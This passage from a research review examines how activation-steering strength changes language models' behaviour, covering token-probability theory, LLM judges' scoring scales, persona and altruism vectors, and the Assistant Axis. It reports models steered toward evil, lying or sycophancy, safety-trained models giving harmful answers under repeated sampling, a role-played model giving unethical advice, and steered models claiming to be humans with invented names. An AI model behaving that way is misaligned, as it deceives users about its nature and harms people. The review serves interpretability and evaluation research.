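"Deadly" becomes more likely relative to "pleasant" at every step, but its own probability peaks near strength 3.5 and then falls as "murderous" becomes more likely. The researchers prove that most tokens behave this way. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of the current next-token distribution, and steering keeps raising that average. Tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and those with the lowest M fall throughout. Every token outside the target concept peaks at a lower strength than any token inside it. Some tokens peak at a negative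 strength, so their probability only falls as steering increases from zero.

A researcher who used the word "deadly" as the sign of an evil persona would record a decline between steering strengths 4 and 8, even though the target concept rose from 91 to almost 100 per cent.

As m grows without bound, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the highest M. The limit is different in a real transformer, which rescales its activations to a standard size before it scores the tokens. Once the steering term is much larger than the rest of the activations, the rescaled result depends almost only on the term's direction. The researchers prove that the scores then approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. The log-ratios therefore have to level off, as Xu and colleagues observed, so the straight line can hold only at moderate strengths.

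Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In the theory, the average prediction error grows with the square of the steering strength near zero, in proportion to how much M varies among the tokens the model is likely to produce. The researchers measured this error on a million tokens of web text and found the predicted U-shape around zero, followed by a plateau at large strengths. Even weak steering adds a little error, so there is no threshold at which the increase begins.

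### The curve for a whole concept

The probability of the target concept, F, is the sum of the probabilities of its tokens. Its log-odds, log[F/(1−F)], rise at a rate equal to the average M of the tokens inside the concept minus the average M of those outside it, with each token weighted by its current probability. This rate is always positive. In the three-word example it rises from 1.05 towards 1.5 as "murderous" replaces "deadly", so the log-odds form a slightly bent line. F is the sigmoid of that line, and a tanh curve is a sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1. The theory therefore gives the shape that von Rütte and colleagues assumed, though the horizontal axis may be somewhat stretched or compressed in places.

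The theory also limits how steep the curve can be. If the highest and lowest M in the vocabulary differ by R, the log-odds of F can rise by at most R per unit of steering. F therefore needs at least 4.4/R units to go from 10 to 90 per cent, or 2.9 units in the example. R is large when some tokens have very different frequencies in the two groups of contexts. F can then rise quickly, but it still passes through all the values in between.

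The probability of other concepts can rise and then fall, as it can for single tokens. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability peaks somewhere in between and approaches zero under strong steering in either direction. One sentence in the paper describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but the theorem and its proof give zero. By analogy, a model shifting from the Assistant to an evil character might pass through a third character, which a yes-or-no judgment of evil would not identify.

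### Eleven models and a permissive judge

The researchers tested the theory on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Nine of the twelve concepts were traits, moods or habits: evil, joy, depression, lying, sycophancy, apathy, humour, impoliteness and optimism. The other three were topics: maths, coding and medicine.

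For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 first-person texts as if it were the concept. The comparison texts either expressed the opposite concept or came from the model under study, given an empty prompt. The researchers derived a vector from the two sets of texts and added it at one layer, at every position of the prompt. Vectors from only ten texts of each kind still produced the effects the theory predicts.

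The researchers first measured next-token probabilities after a single prompt, tracking the eight tokens that were most probable at a steering strength of 200. Most of these rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout. Tokens that became likely under the "evil" vector included "murderous", "deadly" and "terror". The plots confirm that the probabilities of words related to the target concept can peak and decline in real networks. They are weak evidence of how common this is across the vocabulary, because the researchers selected tokens that were probable at a high strength.

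At each steering strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, or 384 in total. Gemma 3 12B scored each completion 1 if the concept was present and 0 if it was absent. The share of ones mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but in the appendix the researchers describe the prediction only as "more often true than false". Lying produced messier curves than joy, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and steering at early layers gave erratic results. At some strengths the most likely next token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the text degenerated, which pulled the curve away from the S-shape.

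The judge was told to give a 1 for any word related to the concept, even if the text made no sense. This is the reverse of exact match, where one wrong token is enough for a failure. Suppose that each token in a reply belongs to the concept with probability p, independently of the others. A reply of L tokens contains at least one such token with probability 1 − (1−p)^L. With L = 100, the judge would give a 1 to 10 per cent of replies when p is only 0.1 per cent, half of them at 0.7 per cent and 90 per cent at 2.3 per cent. Half the replies would therefore get a 1 long before concept words filled half the text. The share of 1s would also rise somewhat more steeply than p. If the log-odds of a concept token rose by 1 per unit of steering, the share of 1s would go from 10 to 90 per cent within 3.1 units, while p would take 4.4 units to cover the same range.

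The judge's instructions also affected where the evil persona seemed to begin. In Gemma 3 1B, the share of "evil" verdicts rose early, dipped and then rose again. The researchers traced the early rise to words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had accepted as evil. They rewrote the instructions so that a reply counted only if malicious harm or cruelty was its dominant meaning, and most of the early rise disappeared. This metric artifact came from how the judge classified replies as evil, not from a cut-off on a graded scale. The researchers plan to try continuous scores but doubt that these alone will solve the problem, since a judge that labels sad replies evil may also give them a substantial evil score. The choice of judge mattered less. Three instruction-tuned judges gave similar curves, though a small base model without such tuning gave unreliable ones.

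### The rise before the first yes

A judge can only detect a concept in text the model has produced. The researchers point out that the probabilities of concept tokens may be changing while still too low for the tokens to appear often in samples, so the share of yes judgments looks almost constant. They mention this about an earlier experiment by Park, Choe and Veitch, in which concepts other than the target seemed unaffected by steering. Alternatively, those concepts may really have stayed the same because their directions were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector.

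A hypothetical case shows how much a sample of 384 could miss. Suppose each reply either shows the evil persona or does not, and the log-odds that it does are −7 without steering and rise by 1 per unit of steering.

| Steering strength | Log-ratio | Probability of an evil reply | Expected yeses among 384 | Chance of no yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0.09% | 0.35 | 70% |
| 1 | −6 | 0.25% | 0.9 | 39% |
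| 2 | −5 | 0.7% | 2.6 | 8% |
| 3 | −4 | 1.8% | 7 | 0.1% |
| 5 | −2 | 12% | 46 | close to 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 50% | 192 | close to 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 88% | 338 | close to 0 |

By strength 3, the log-ratio has moved three sevenths of the way to the crossover point, while the share of yeses has risen by less than two percentage points. On a plot from 0 to 100 per cent, the curve looks flat up to strength 3, so a reader might place the start of the evil persona near strength 4.

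The small sample explains only part of this impression. Seven yeses among 384 replies are easy to tell from none, so the change is visible in the raw counts by strength 3, and the plot looks flat there because of its scale. At strengths 0 and 1, the counts are uninformative because the probability is below 1/n (0.26 per cent here), the approximate floor that *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives for n samples. Errors by the judge can raise this floor. If it wrongly labels 1 per cent of harmless replies as evil, it adds about four false yeses at each low strength, more than the expected number of real ones at strengths 0, 1 and 2. Sampling more replies does not remove that error.

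Even without steering, a model may have many behaviours that are too rare to show up in a single answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked safety-trained models the same 313 harmful questions. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the questions.

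Angell and colleagues also used steering to estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples. They sample from a model steered to produce harmful answers more often. To correct for the steering, they weight each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the steered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand. They used the same method for sycophancy and hallucination, counting a trait as present if its score was at least 50 out of 100. Researchers could use the method to estimate the low end of a persona's dose curve, provided that the judge makes few mistakes.

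In the invented case, plotting the log-ratio removes the apparent onset near strength 4, but the share of evil replies still rises from 12 to 88 per cent between strengths 5 and 9, which users would notice. It is harder to say whether this rise is steep compared with those in other models, because a unit of steering does not mean the same thing in each model. Von Rütte and colleagues, for example, tried strengths up to 128 on Llama 2 and up to 512 on Mistral.

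No one has yet checked this account by scoring the same steered replies with both yes-or-no verdicts and the probabilities of concept tokens. In a February 2026 talk on *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Garreau showed token probabilities for strengths from 0 to 200, but showed the share of replies judged to show the trait for strengths from −40 to 40. Each token plot also follows a single prompt, while the judged shares are averages over 12 prompts. A direct test would record both measures for the same replies at closely spaced strengths, much as Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same arithmetic answers with a second metric.

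### What token sets leave out

The researchers acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely correspond to well-defined sets of tokens, and that real contexts mix several concepts. Much of the mathematics holds anyway. The straight line for two tokens depends on linear scoring and perfect training, and the formula for the log-odds of F works for any set of tokens. The disjoint sets guarantee that every target token has a positive M and no other token does, so steering always makes the target concept more likely.

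The connection between a set of tokens and a character is weaker. Steering towards "lying" made tokens such as "thieves", "absurd" and "truth" likely. A liar can use exactly the same words as an honest person, so no list of words can separate the two. The word "murderous" may come from a villain or from a person condemning a crime, and the permissive judge would accept either as evil. A steering vector can similarly miss its intended concept. Von Rütte and colleagues derived one from examples of appropriate and inappropriate replies, where refusing was appropriate only if the request was toxic. The vector changed how often the models complied, whether or not the request was toxic.

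The theory also covers only one token at a time. In a full reply, each token affects the probabilities of the ones that follow, and many small shifts can add up. Suppose a cruel reply and a kind one differ in 20 word choices, and each unit of steering adds 1 to the log-ratio of the two replies for each choice, or 20 in total. If these are the only two possible replies, the probability of the cruel one goes from 10 to 90 per cent within 0.22 units of steering, compared with 4.4 for a single word choice. The change would still be continuous, but a researcher who tested only whole-number strengths would almost certainly see it as a switch.

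## Graded trait scores, questionnaires and choices under steering

A judge that scores replies from 0 to 100 can give an intermediate score to one that is slightly careless or a little cruel, which a yes-or-no judge can't do. If a steered model gives such replies as it shifts to a new persona, graded scores should show them. Researchers have scored about a hundred traits this way, and in one case they also recorded what the steered model chose to do. The resulting curves include near-straight lines, sudden jumps, and rises followed by falls.

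### A straight line and a leap

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along ten directions, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension. Extraversion, for example, runs from "solitary" to "outgoing". They computed each direction as a difference of averages and used steering strengths from −1 to 2.

GPT-4.1-mini scored the steered model's answers to two sets of questions. The first set was the 44 items of a standard Big Five questionnaire, rewritten as everyday scenarios because models' descriptions of themselves often differ from their behaviour. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 on this set and from 0 to 100 on the second, separate set.

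On the questionnaire, scores rose almost in a straight line, and strength and score correlated above 0.9 for most traits. The exception was "dependable", which levelled off, probably because the unsteered model was already about as dependable as the scale allows. The ratings from 0 to 100 were less regular, as five of the ten traits show:

| Trait | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
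|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

The "solitary" score rises fairly steadily with steering strength, while the "careless" score jumps 81 points between strengths 0 and 1. Judge models from Anthropic and Google scored carelessness within two points of GPT-4.1-mini at every strength, so the jump is not specific to one judge. It does depend on the layer where the vector is added. These scores come from steering at layer 20, and in a separate test at strength 1, carelessness scored only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25.

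The jump is compatible with the high correlations on the questionnaire, since even the four scores for "careless" correlate with strength at 0.93. It doesn't show a discontinuity either, because the table has no strengths between 0 and 1.

A cut-off would hide the difference between these traits. If an evaluator counted a trait as present when its mean score exceeded 50, "careless" would change from absent to present between strengths 0 and 1, and "solitary" between strengths 1 and 2. The two changes would look the same, although "solitary" rose by only 16 points between those strengths, about as much as in the step before.

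Yes-or-no outcomes can also barely change while a trait score rises sharply. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the unsteered model gave unsafe answers 25.3 per cent of the time. Steering towards "careless" at strength 1 raised this only to 29.1 per cent. Carelessness may have little to do with refusal, or the model may have been far from the point where it stops refusing most of the requests. The rate of unsafe answers alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

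Feng and colleagues also found some evidence that in-between steering strengths are useful. In 800 dialogue turns, a second process chose strengths to suit the situation, and a judge compared the steered reply with the unsteered one. The judge preferred the steered reply 83.4 per cent of the time when strengths could take any value from −2 to 2, 82.1 per cent when they were limited to nine levels, and 75.2 per cent when they could only be −1, 0 or 1. The last restriction also ruled out strengths beyond ±1, which may account for part of the drop.

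### Scores that rise and then fall

Stronger steering can eventually lower trait scores. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20. Their 50 behaviours included stock characters such as pirates, personality traits, misbehaviour such as deception, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each reply for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's token probabilities. Trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths.

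As with the yes-or-no questions, a drop in the trait score under strong steering does not mean that the Assistant persona came back. Suppose that at strengths 1, 4, 8 and 16 the mean trait score is 40, 70, 60 and 30, and mean coherence is 85, 70, 40 and 5. With a cut-off of 50, the verdicts on the trait are no, yes, yes and no. But a coherence score of 5 at strength 16 means that the replies barely make sense, so they belong to no recognisable character. Trait scores under steering should therefore be reported with coherence scores.

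A few behaviours, mostly formatting, benefited from stronger steering, likely because text can keep features such as double spacing even after it loses its meaning.

Because trait scores rise and then fall, the slope of a line fitted to them also depends on the range of steering strengths. In the invented case above, a line through the first two points slopes upwards, but a line through all four slopes downwards. Bas and Novak report that the trait scores of most personas had a negative slope, which would be puzzling if steering simply strengthened a trait. Their steering strengths are not comparable with those of Feng and colleagues, who used different vectors and a different model.

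Even for a single persona, the steering strength at which the trait score peaks can vary. When Bas and Novak computed the vector for a vegan persona from few examples, the score peaked at a low strength. With more examples, the score kept rising at higher strengths, and the replies became incoherent at a higher strength too. The strength at which a persona seems to break down therefore depends partly on how well the researcher has estimated its vector.

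The way refusals are scored can also change the shape of the curve. Bas and Novak treated them as missing data, along with replies for which the judge put less than a quarter of its probability on numbers. If 60 of 100 replies score 80 on average and the other 40 are refusals, the mean is 80 when refusals are excluded and 48 when they count as zero. If stronger steering removed the refusals and the new replies also scored 80, the mean would stay at 80 with refusals excluded but rise from 48 to 80 with refusals counted as zero.

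In their results, the general shape of the curve is a safer finding than the ranking of the categories, which changed between tests. In the test of different strengths, stock characters and formatting habits had the highest peaks, and personality traits peaked lower. In a later comparison with prompting, steered personality traits averaged 90.8 and steered stock characters averaged 67.1.

### Ratings, money and cooperation

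A judge's trait score reflects how a reply sounds, and a model may sound generous while choosing to keep money for itself. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared trait scores with decisions. They had Qwen 2.5-7B play games from experimental economics while steering it at layer 20 with an altruism vector, at strengths from −5 to 5. In each game the model stated a decision and briefly justified it. GPT-4.1-mini rated the reply for altruism from 0 to 100 and separately extracted the decision. Replies became less coherent at the extremes, so Sun and Zhang focused on strengths between −3 and 3.

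In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at strength 3. Altruism ratings also rose, mostly between strengths 0 and 3. The ratings rose fastest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the model can only cooperate or defect. Sun and Zhang attribute this largely to the two-way choice. The judge rated defection as unaltruistic, so the mean rating followed the share of replies that cooperated.

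If, for example, the judge gives 15 to every defection and 85 to every cooperation, the mean rating is 15 + 70q, where q is the share of cooperative replies. When q rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the mean rises from 29 to 71, although every reply still scores either 15 or 85. Such a rating looks graded but records only a yes-or-no outcome. In the Dictator Game, the model could also have become more generous a few dollars at a time, but the average gift does not show whether it did.

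The rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma impose a cut-off by allowing only cooperation or defection, much as greedy decoding imposes one on yes-or-no answers. A sharp rise in cooperation therefore matters to the other player even if the model's disposition to cooperate grows gradually.

Ratings and decisions often moved by different amounts. In the Apology Game, the model decides how much to pay a player it earlier caused to lose $100. Between strengths 0 and 5, the altruism rating tripled, while the payment grew by only half. The model's vocabulary changed much more. The word "payoff" appeared 2.5 times per reply at strength −3, 1.5 times without steering and 0.06 times at strength 3. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less regular effects. Below strength −2, the model offered more money in the Dictator Game and in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the split, but the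 ratings did not rise as clearly.

Steering with a forgiveness vector sometimes moved ratings and decisions in opposite directions. Positive steering raised the forgiveness rating in all eight scenarios, but decisions became less forgiving in the games about trusting a player who had broken trust, paying to punish someone and choosing a partner. In the trust games, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30, and the judge rated these replies as highly forgiving. The unsteered model more often expressed sympathy for the other player and emphasised the possible gains from investing.

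As the dose increased, a cut-off on the rating would therefore show a forgiving persona emerging, while a cut-off on the amount sent would show one disappearing. The shape of the rating curve also differed between games, even with the same vector and judge. Ratings rose quickly and then levelled off in the trust games, but rose slowly and then faster in the games about choosing a partner.

Sun and Zhang had a third measure, the projection of the model's activations onto the altruism vector, but their published projections come from an experiment with prompts. Before each game, they gave the model one of five altruistic instructions, one of five self-interested instructions, or no instruction, and they collected 50 replies per game in each condition. Compared with no instruction, altruistic instructions raised both the judge's ratings and the projections, while self-interested instructions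 changed both little. The ratings and the projections therefore agree fairly well under prompting.

The same projection would reveal little under steering, because adding the vector raises the projection linearly with steering strength, whether or not the model's behaviour changes. A fairer test would run the steered replies through the unsteered model and measure the projection there. This could show whether the replies themselves become more altruistic by that measure, and at what steering strength.

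The study is also limited to one small model, and it used GPT-4.1-mini both to rate the replies and to extract the decisions. But a shared bias would not easily explain the cases where the ratings and decisions disagree, since a judge that confused the two would have made them agree.

### Sorting dose curves into classes

Researchers can also apply cut-offs after scoring, when they reduce a whole dose curve to a label. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, did this for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits included a therapist's empathy, sarcasm, patience with schoolchildren and resourcefulness in carrying out tasks. The researchers steered the models at several layers with strengths from 0 to 2.5, and gpt-oss-20b gave each reply a whole-number score from 0 to 100. They classified each trait by its mean score without steering (the baseline)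 and the change in score between strengths 0 and 2.5, averaged over the layers.

A trait is "natural" if the baseline is at least 70 and the change at most 10. It is "steerable" if the baseline is below 70 and the change at least 10, with an upward trend in at least one layer. It is "intractable" if the baseline is below 70 and the change at most 10, or if the researchers could not obtain a usable vector. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural and 1 intractable. gpt-oss-20b had 18 steerable, 29 natural and 5 intractable, excluding "evil", for which the model would not produce the necessary examples.

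Four invented traits show what these rules do near the cut-offs:

| Invented trait | Baseline | Score at strength 2.5 | Change | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactful | 71 | 80 | 9 | natural |
| Frank | 69 | 78 | 9 | intractable |
| Witty | 69 | 80 | 11 | steerable |
| Modest | 71 | 82 | 11 | none |

"Tactful" and "frank" respond identically to steering, with scores two points apart at every strength. Yet "tactful" looks like a behaviour that training has made a default, and "frank" looks like one that the model resists. "Witty", which counts as easy to steer, differs from "frank" only in changing by two more points.

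In gpt-oss-20b, the trait "optimistic" falls into the gap shown in the last row. Its baseline of 76.0 and change of 10.3 fit none of the three definitions. Zeng and colleagues counted it as steerable.

They do describe the classes as a coarse partition, and they tested other cut-offs. Moving the cut-off for change to 5 or 15 reclassified up to 10 traits per model, nearly a fifth of the total, but broad patterns held. For example, the nine traits for carrying out tasks remained almost entirely natural. They report that moving the baseline cut-off from 70 to 65 or 75 changed no labels. This is surprising, because six traits across the two models had baselines within five points of 70, and under the written definitions nearly any such trait should move to another class or no longer fit one. The result would make sense if they counted every trait with a change above 10 as steerable, whatever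 its baseline.

Zeng and colleagues also see two clusters when they plot baseline against change, one of natural traits and one of steerable traits. A cut-off does little harm if it falls in a gap between clusters. Few traits have a baseline near 70, which supports this defence, but ten traits change group when the other cut-off is moved, which counts against it.

Averaging over layers can hide a leap at a single layer. Feng and colleagues tested steering at five layers, although they used a different model and a steering strength of 1. "Careless" gained about 82 points at layer 20 but only 23 on average across the five. "Nervous" gained 32.5 points at layer 20 and 10.5 on average, which is half a point above the cut-off for a steerable trait.

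The change is calculated only from the scores at the first and last strengths, so it can also miss a rise followed by a fall. A trait that scored 30 without steering, 75 at strength 1.5 and 38 at strength 2.5 would have a change of 8 and count as intractable. Large falls also get the same label as no movement. The score for "humorous" in gpt-oss-20b fell by 27.4 points under steering towards humour, and Zeng and colleagues list it among the natural traits.

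### What a point on the judge's scale is worth

These comparisons treat the difference between 10 and 20 on a judge's scale as equal to the difference between 50 and 60, and no one has shown that it is. If only the order of the scores has meaning, the scale is ordinal, and any relabelling that preserves the order is equally legitimate. Suppose every reply scores 20 at the first dose, then 40, 60 and 80 at the next three. Relabelling these scores as 5, 10, 90 and 95 turns the straight line into something close to a step. If the scale is only ordinal, neither shape describes the model better.

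Research on judges gives good reasons to doubt that their scores are as fine-grained as the scale allows. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) counted how often three judges gave each score from 0 to 100. Each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and so unevenly that the spread was equivalent to about 9 to 12 equally common scores. One judge, a DeepSeek model, gave 85, 75, 65 or 45 in 70 per cent of its ratings.

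In extreme cases, a judge uses a graded scale as if it had only two marks. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had language models mark essays from the Thai bar exam. In one set, where several judges each gave 15 scores, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 3.5 or 7.5. Its average over 150 scores was 5.03, though it almost never gave a mark near that. A dose curve built from such averages would mainly show how often the judge chose the higher mark.

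*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that two other judges, Qwen models scoring mathematical solutions, put most of their scores near 10 on a scale from 1 to 10. If a judge scored a persona this way, the persona could keep strengthening after its scores had levelled off. This may have contributed to the flat line for "dependable", though that model may already have been as dependable as it could get.

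The choice of rating scale also affects scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compared a scale from 0 to 100 with a five-point scale after converting both to the same range. On a test of how well models follow instructions, the two scores differed by more than 10 points for 24 per cent of items and by more than 20 for 13 per cent. Rounding to five evenly spaced levels shifts a score by at most 12.5 points, so it cannot explain the larger differences. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that scores are not fully consistent across scales, and that model judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

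The order of the scores is more stable than their values. When *Judging What We Cannot Solve* varied the judge's instructions, the level of the scores shifted, but the rankings of the solutions correlated above 0.9. This would be expected if the order of the scale is meaningful but its intervals are not.

Averaging over the judge's token probabilities removes some of the bunching, but it assumes that points on the scale are equally spaced. *TrustJudge* shows that the mean can separate two distributions with the same most likely score. But different distributions can also have the same mean, which is 50 whether the judge puts all its probability on 50 or splits it equally between 0 and 100.

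With ordinal scores, even the direction of a change in the mean can depend on the numbers used as labels. Suppose every reply scores 50 at one dose, and at the next dose half the replies score 20 and half score 70. The mean falls from 50 to 45. If the judge had used 95 instead of 70, the order of the scores would be the same, but the mean would rise to 57.5. A rise in the mean is independent of the labels only when scores shift upwards across the whole distribution.

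The choice of scale also affects how resistant a trait seems. Feng and colleagues concluded that safety training made their model resist "self-interested", because strength 1 raised its score by only 4.9 points, compared with 15.8 for "solitary". If we divide the scores by 100 and convert them to log-odds as though they were probabilities, the increases are much closer, at 0.55 and 0.68. "Self-interested" then rises almost linearly, by 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 from one strength to the next. "Careless" still jumps by 5.2 between strengths 0 and 1, compared with 1.4 in the step before and 1.6 in the step after. Log-odds are not inherently better than the original scale, because a trait score is not a probability. But the conversion shows that the resistance of "self-interested" depends heavily on the scale, and that the jump in "careless" is harder to remove by changing the scale.

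Feng and colleagues had three human experts rate 200 of the questionnaire answers from 1 to 5. Scores from the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, correlated with theirs at 0.91 on average, and the overall means were 3.28 and 3.29. This is good evidence that the judge recognises the traits. It does not establish that the steps between adjacent scores are equal, because human ratings may be ordinal too. The answers also came from four steering strengths, and large differences between answers make a high correlation easier to reach.

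The sums of money in the games avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on how a judge labels them. A rise from $15 to $55 is always $40, but it is still a matter of interpretation whether the first $10 given away reflects as much altruism as the last.

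## Loss of the Assistant identity under steering and in conversation

Researchers compute projections from a model's activations, which gives them a graded measure without a judge's scale. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues used projections to track how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved from their default persona. They also had judges label who seemed to be speaking in each reply and whether the reply was harmful.

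### Building the axis from 275 roles

For each role, the researchers combined five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. They collected another 1,200 replies from the default persona, using the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none.

GPT-4.1-mini then judged how far each reply took on its role. A reply was "fully role-playing" if the model assumed the role without mentioning that it was an AI, and "somewhat role-playing" if it still called itself an AI but showed some attributes of the role. The label "no role-playing" covered refusals and other replies that did not take on the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations separately over the full and the partial replies if there were at least ten of that kind, so a role such as "robot" could have two vectors.

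The Assistant Axis is the average default activation minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. It is similar to the main direction of variation among the roles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The default persona lies within 3 per cent of one end of the range that the roles cover along this main direction. On each of the next nine directions of variation, it is at least 27 per cent of the range from either end.

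A low projection on the axis means the model has moved away from the default persona, but does not identify which persona has replaced it. An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on persona vectors, calls the space of personas remarkably low-dimensional. That description fits Gemma better than Llama, because accounting for 70 per cent of the variation among role vectors takes four directions in Gemma and 19 in Llama.

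The axis is easy to reproduce. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen3-32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions. Its cosine similarity to the published axis was 0.964, about the same as between two of their own runs (0.969). They then built a separate axis for each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, although two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. Projection on the English axis may therefore be a poor measure of how Assistant-like the model is in Swahili.

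### From Qwen to Alex Carter

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects a model's identity by steering models along it while the models answered questions in a role. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, because unsteered models typically adopt these roles but still call themselves an AI. Each role had four system prompts and five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?", giving 1,000 combinations.

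DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each reply came from the Assistant or from someone else. Other speakers counted as human if they gave a human name or described lived experience, nonhuman if they had an invented, software-like name such as "AccountBot", and mystical if they spoke in esoteric or theatrical language.

As the researchers steered further from the Assistant, all three models took on other identities more often. Llama did so most readily, and its identities were evenly split between human and nonhuman. It often claimed to be human even without steering, and introduced itself as Ethan Thompson when told to act as a planner. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Qwen human ones. At the highest strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. Qwen's prose also became more mystical and poetic, but it often still claimed a birthplace or years of experience.

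When Qwen was assigned the role of a debugger and asked "What is your name?", the unsteered model answered that it was Qwen, a language model from Tongyi Lab. With some steering, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more steering, it gave its name as C-17 and described praying to the god of the code.

A reply can't be halfway between "Qwen" and "Alex Carter", but the share of replies that give a human name can be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. The name also affects the words that follow, as an opening Yes or No does. A model that has just called itself Alex Carter is more likely to go on to describe a career than its training.

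Such a set of replies is a mixture of distinct kinds whose proportions change with steering strength. Qwen's identity did switch between the two quoted replies. But to show that the model switches at a particular strength, a researcher would need to find a jump, between closely spaced strengths, in the share of replies in which it claims to be human. Single examples are weak evidence of such a jump. If the share were 10 per cent at one strength and 20 per cent at the next, a researcher who drew one reply at each would see Qwen followed by a human 18 per cent of the time, and the reverse 8 per cent of the time.

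A share that changes gradually could also hide abrupt changes if each prompt switches completely at its own steering strength, as with the averages over persona statements. Drawing many replies to the same prompt would settle this. One conversation in the paper, which involves no steering, suggests what they might show. Qwen, playing an information broker, had been giving unethical advice. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, so the same conversation could lead to either kind of reply at that point.

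The character also changes twice in the debugger example, from the Assistant to Alex Carter and then to C-17. A curve that only distinguished the Assistant from all other characters would show the first change but not the second.

### Room for partial adoption

A model can also adopt part of a role. The judge in the steering experiment had three more labels, "ambiguous", "other" and "nonsensical", but none was meant for this. "Ambiguous" covered replies with an unclear speaker or contradictory claims about being an AI. A reply from an AI that was openly acting a role counted as the Assistant. The earlier three-way label would have treated some of these replies differently, as the written instructions for the two judges show:

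| Reply | Earlier role-play label | Label in the steering experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is a language model, not an accountant, and offers help | none | Assistant |
| Introduces itself as an "AI Nutritionist" and offers dietary guidance | somewhat | Assistant |
| Calls itself "AccountBot" and never mentions being an AI | fully | nonhuman |
| Introduces itself as Alex Carter, an experienced developer | fully | human |
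| Calls itself "Ka'zion" and speaks of the whispers of the cosmos | fully | mystical |

The steering labels therefore record the step from partial to full adoption but not the step before it. This suited the purpose of the experiment, which was to find out when models lose their identity as an AI. Yet it can make the adoption of a role look later and more sudden than it is. Imagine four doses at which the replies divide as follows:

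| Dose | No role-playing | Somewhat | Fully | Average, with none = 0, somewhat = 1, fully = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 5% | 25% | 70% | 1.65 |

The share of full adoption rises by 5, 20 and 40 points, so the model seems to switch to the character between doses 3 and 4. The average rises by nearly equal amounts, but averaging treats the two steps between labels as equal. In the table of shares, which doesn't depend on that assumption, the share of replies without any role-playing had already halved by dose 2.

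Some boundaries between labels depend on a single phrase. A reply that denies being a large language model "in a classical sense" and clarifies what that means is still labeled Assistant, but without those words it can be labeled as another persona. If the model gives itself a human name, the reply is always labeled human. When steered towards the far end of the axis, Gemma introduced itself as Dr. Evelyn Veritas and described truth as "a symphony of contradictions". Under the written rule, that reply is labeled human despite its mystical style.

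As with the altruism vector, steering along the axis changes the projection directly, so the projection cannot simply replace the labels here. *Many Are My Names* (2026) addresses a similar problem when steering along other directions. It steers with individual features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate components, and measures at later layers how far each feature moves the model along an axis between the Assistant and other personas. Any feature that happens to point along the axis will cause some movement, so the paper uses random features to estimate how much to expect from the direction alone. A similar correction could let researchers compare projections with labels for the same steered replies.

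### Drift over fifteen turns

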